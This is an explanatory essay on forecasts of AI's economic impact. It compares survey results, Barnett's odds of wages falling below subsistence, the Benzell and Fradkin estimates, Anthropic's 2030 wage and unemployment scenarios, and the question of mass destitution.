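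The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues in August 2026. Half answered about 2027 and half about 2030, and the table gives the median answers for 2030.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When AI "will be able to do" each of eight tasks "as well as a skilled professional" | Six of the eight by 2030 |
| What share of the tasks AI can do "people will regularly use it for at work in 2030" | 40% |
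| Whether AI "will have taken over the task from workers" or will be helping them | AI takes over about half |
| How long a suitable task takes with AI, including "checking and fixing the AI's work" | About a third less time |
| How long someone who loses a job to AI and must change occupation will take to find work | About eight months |

Of the respondents, 52 per cent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees, and 39 per cent expected that it would have made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. Another 40 per cent thought it would never make such a discovery. People were more cautious about their own jobs. The median office or professional worker thought AI would be able to do 27 per cent of their work by 2030, although their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 per cent.

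### Forecasts of wages

Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that Goldman expects little change in 2027 and more displacement in later years. Political resistance could slow the displacement. Voters opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 recent local ballot measures.

Barnett gives the starkest long-term forecast, a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He guessed these odds rather than calculating them from a model. In his essay for Epoch AI, he calls 1 in 3 somewhat low and says it partly reflects his hope that new technology will keep making human work more productive.

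Together, the two figures imply that the annual risk of wages falling below subsistence is about 2 per cent for the first 20 years and 0.9 per cent for the next 80. If wages have not fallen that far after 20 years, there is an even chance that they will in the following 80. The higher early risk is surprising, since Barnett's argument is stronger for the distant future, when innovation has slowed. It makes more sense if he thinks that much of the early danger comes from AI workers multiplying faster than factories and railways.

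In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin estimated the chance that the world's average real wage would be higher 100 years after AGI than it is today. Benzell put it at 70 per cent and Fradkin at about 80 per cent, though the written summary describes Fradkin as agnostic. Reading Restrepo's paper raised Benzell's estimate only to 71 per cent.

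Benzell also thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the labour share would fall sharply, perhaps to between 5 and 20 per cent. He doubted that it would reach zero, because some payments have to go to a person. His example was a Jewish ritual in which parents give five silver coins to a member of a priestly family after the birth of a first son. Fradkin replied that people might accept a virtual priest. Even if they didn't, such payments would support very few people.

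These forecasts are about different things. Barnett asks whether wages will fall below subsistence at any time in the next century, whether or not AGI arrives. Benzell and Fradkin assume that AGI arrives and humanity survives, and compare wages 100 years later with today's. If average pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000, their forecast would be wrong, but people could still live on their wages. Benzell puts the chance of any fall at 30 per cent, so his chance of a fall below subsistence must be lower, which is far from Barnett's estimate.

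### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios but do not say how likely each one is. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and those in all other occupations. Cognitive occupations employ 62 per cent of American workers. In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks, and the people it displaces look for work, often in non-cognitive occupations. The table gives the results for the start of 2030, with changes in output and wages measured relative to a world without AI.

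| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI has reached | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs stays far above subsistence. It ends up only slightly lower than in mid-2026, because the growth that would have happened without AI offsets most of the loss. The bigger danger for these workers is unemployment, which reaches 17.9 per cent in their group. Compared with a world without AI, workers as a whole earn about the same and capital owners' income is 81 per cent higher, so almost all the extra output goes to capital owners.

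How quickly employers can cut wages determines how much of the harm comes as lower pay and how much as lost jobs. If wages adjust at once, unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6 per cent, but their pay is 42 per cent lower than without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay is 2.8 per cent higher than without AI, but nearly a quarter of them are unemployed. Someone tracking only pay or only unemployment could therefore miss the harm.

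The average wage also depends on how easily investors can add capital. In the extreme scenario, it is 9.7 per cent higher under the paper's main assumption, 9.2 per cent lower if capital is slow to expand, and 30 per cent higher if investors can add unlimited capital at the usual return.

Some of the model's simplifications make the outcome look better. In the model, a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician earns as much as every other electrician right away, and unemployment does not reduce spending, which would cause further layoffs. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so people can always move into physical work. If robots could do that work too, its wages might fall instead of rising by a third. The paper stops at 2030 largely for this reason.

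In the extreme scenario, payments equal to about 9 per cent of output would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. That is about what Social Security and Medicare, the main American programmes for older people, cost now. If AI instead replaced people without making production much more efficient, compensation would use up 84 per cent of the gain in output. The paper shows what governments could afford but, because its model leaves out politics, does not forecast whether they would pay.

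### Who people expect to gain

None of the survey's five questions is about poverty, inequality or who will benefit. Korinek and colleagues fed the answers into their model and got a median rise in average wages of 2.6 per cent by 2030. That figure depends partly on the model, because the respondents were not asked to forecast wages.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI was more likely to help or harm them personally. 76 per cent of the experts expected to benefit, compared with 24 per cent of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, by 64 per cent to 39 per cent. The experts know more about AI but are also more likely to earn money from it.

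Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various outcomes deserved. 71 per cent thought that AI worsening economic inequality, by benefiting some people far more than others, deserved substantial or extreme concern. This outcome involves people losing ground relative to others, which is different from falling into poverty.

In 2017 the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether robots and AI would bring benefits large enough to compensate the workers they harmed for lost wages, and most agreed that they would. The survey did not cover whether the people who gained would actually compensate those workers.

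### Forecasts of destitution

Barnett gives odds only for wages, Benzell and Fradkin write about average pay and the labour share, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives dates for when AI will have certain abilities. None of them gives a probability that most people will have too little to live on.

Barnett's figures aren't enough on their own to forecast mass destitution. Suppose a reader accepts his 1 in 3 chance for the next 20 years, thinks there is then a 50 per cent chance that most people own too little to live on, and puts the chance that governments and charities fail to support them at 20 per cent. The chance of mass destitution by this route is about 3 per cent. If another reader accepts the first two figures but raises the last to 80 per cent, the result is about 13 per cent. The two readers disagree only about whether governments and charities would provide enough support,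 which Barnett's forecast doesn't cover. The forecast also leaves out a future in which average wages stay high because some workers earn a great deal while millions of others earn almost nothing.

Forecasters could ask directly what percentage of a country's people will have less than $3 a day in 2045, at 2026 prices, from wages, property, gifts and public support combined. They could also ask how likely AI is to be doing nearly all work by then, and what the percentage would be if it were. The answers would help distinguish people who expect little destitution because they doubt the technology from those who expect little because they trust their governments.
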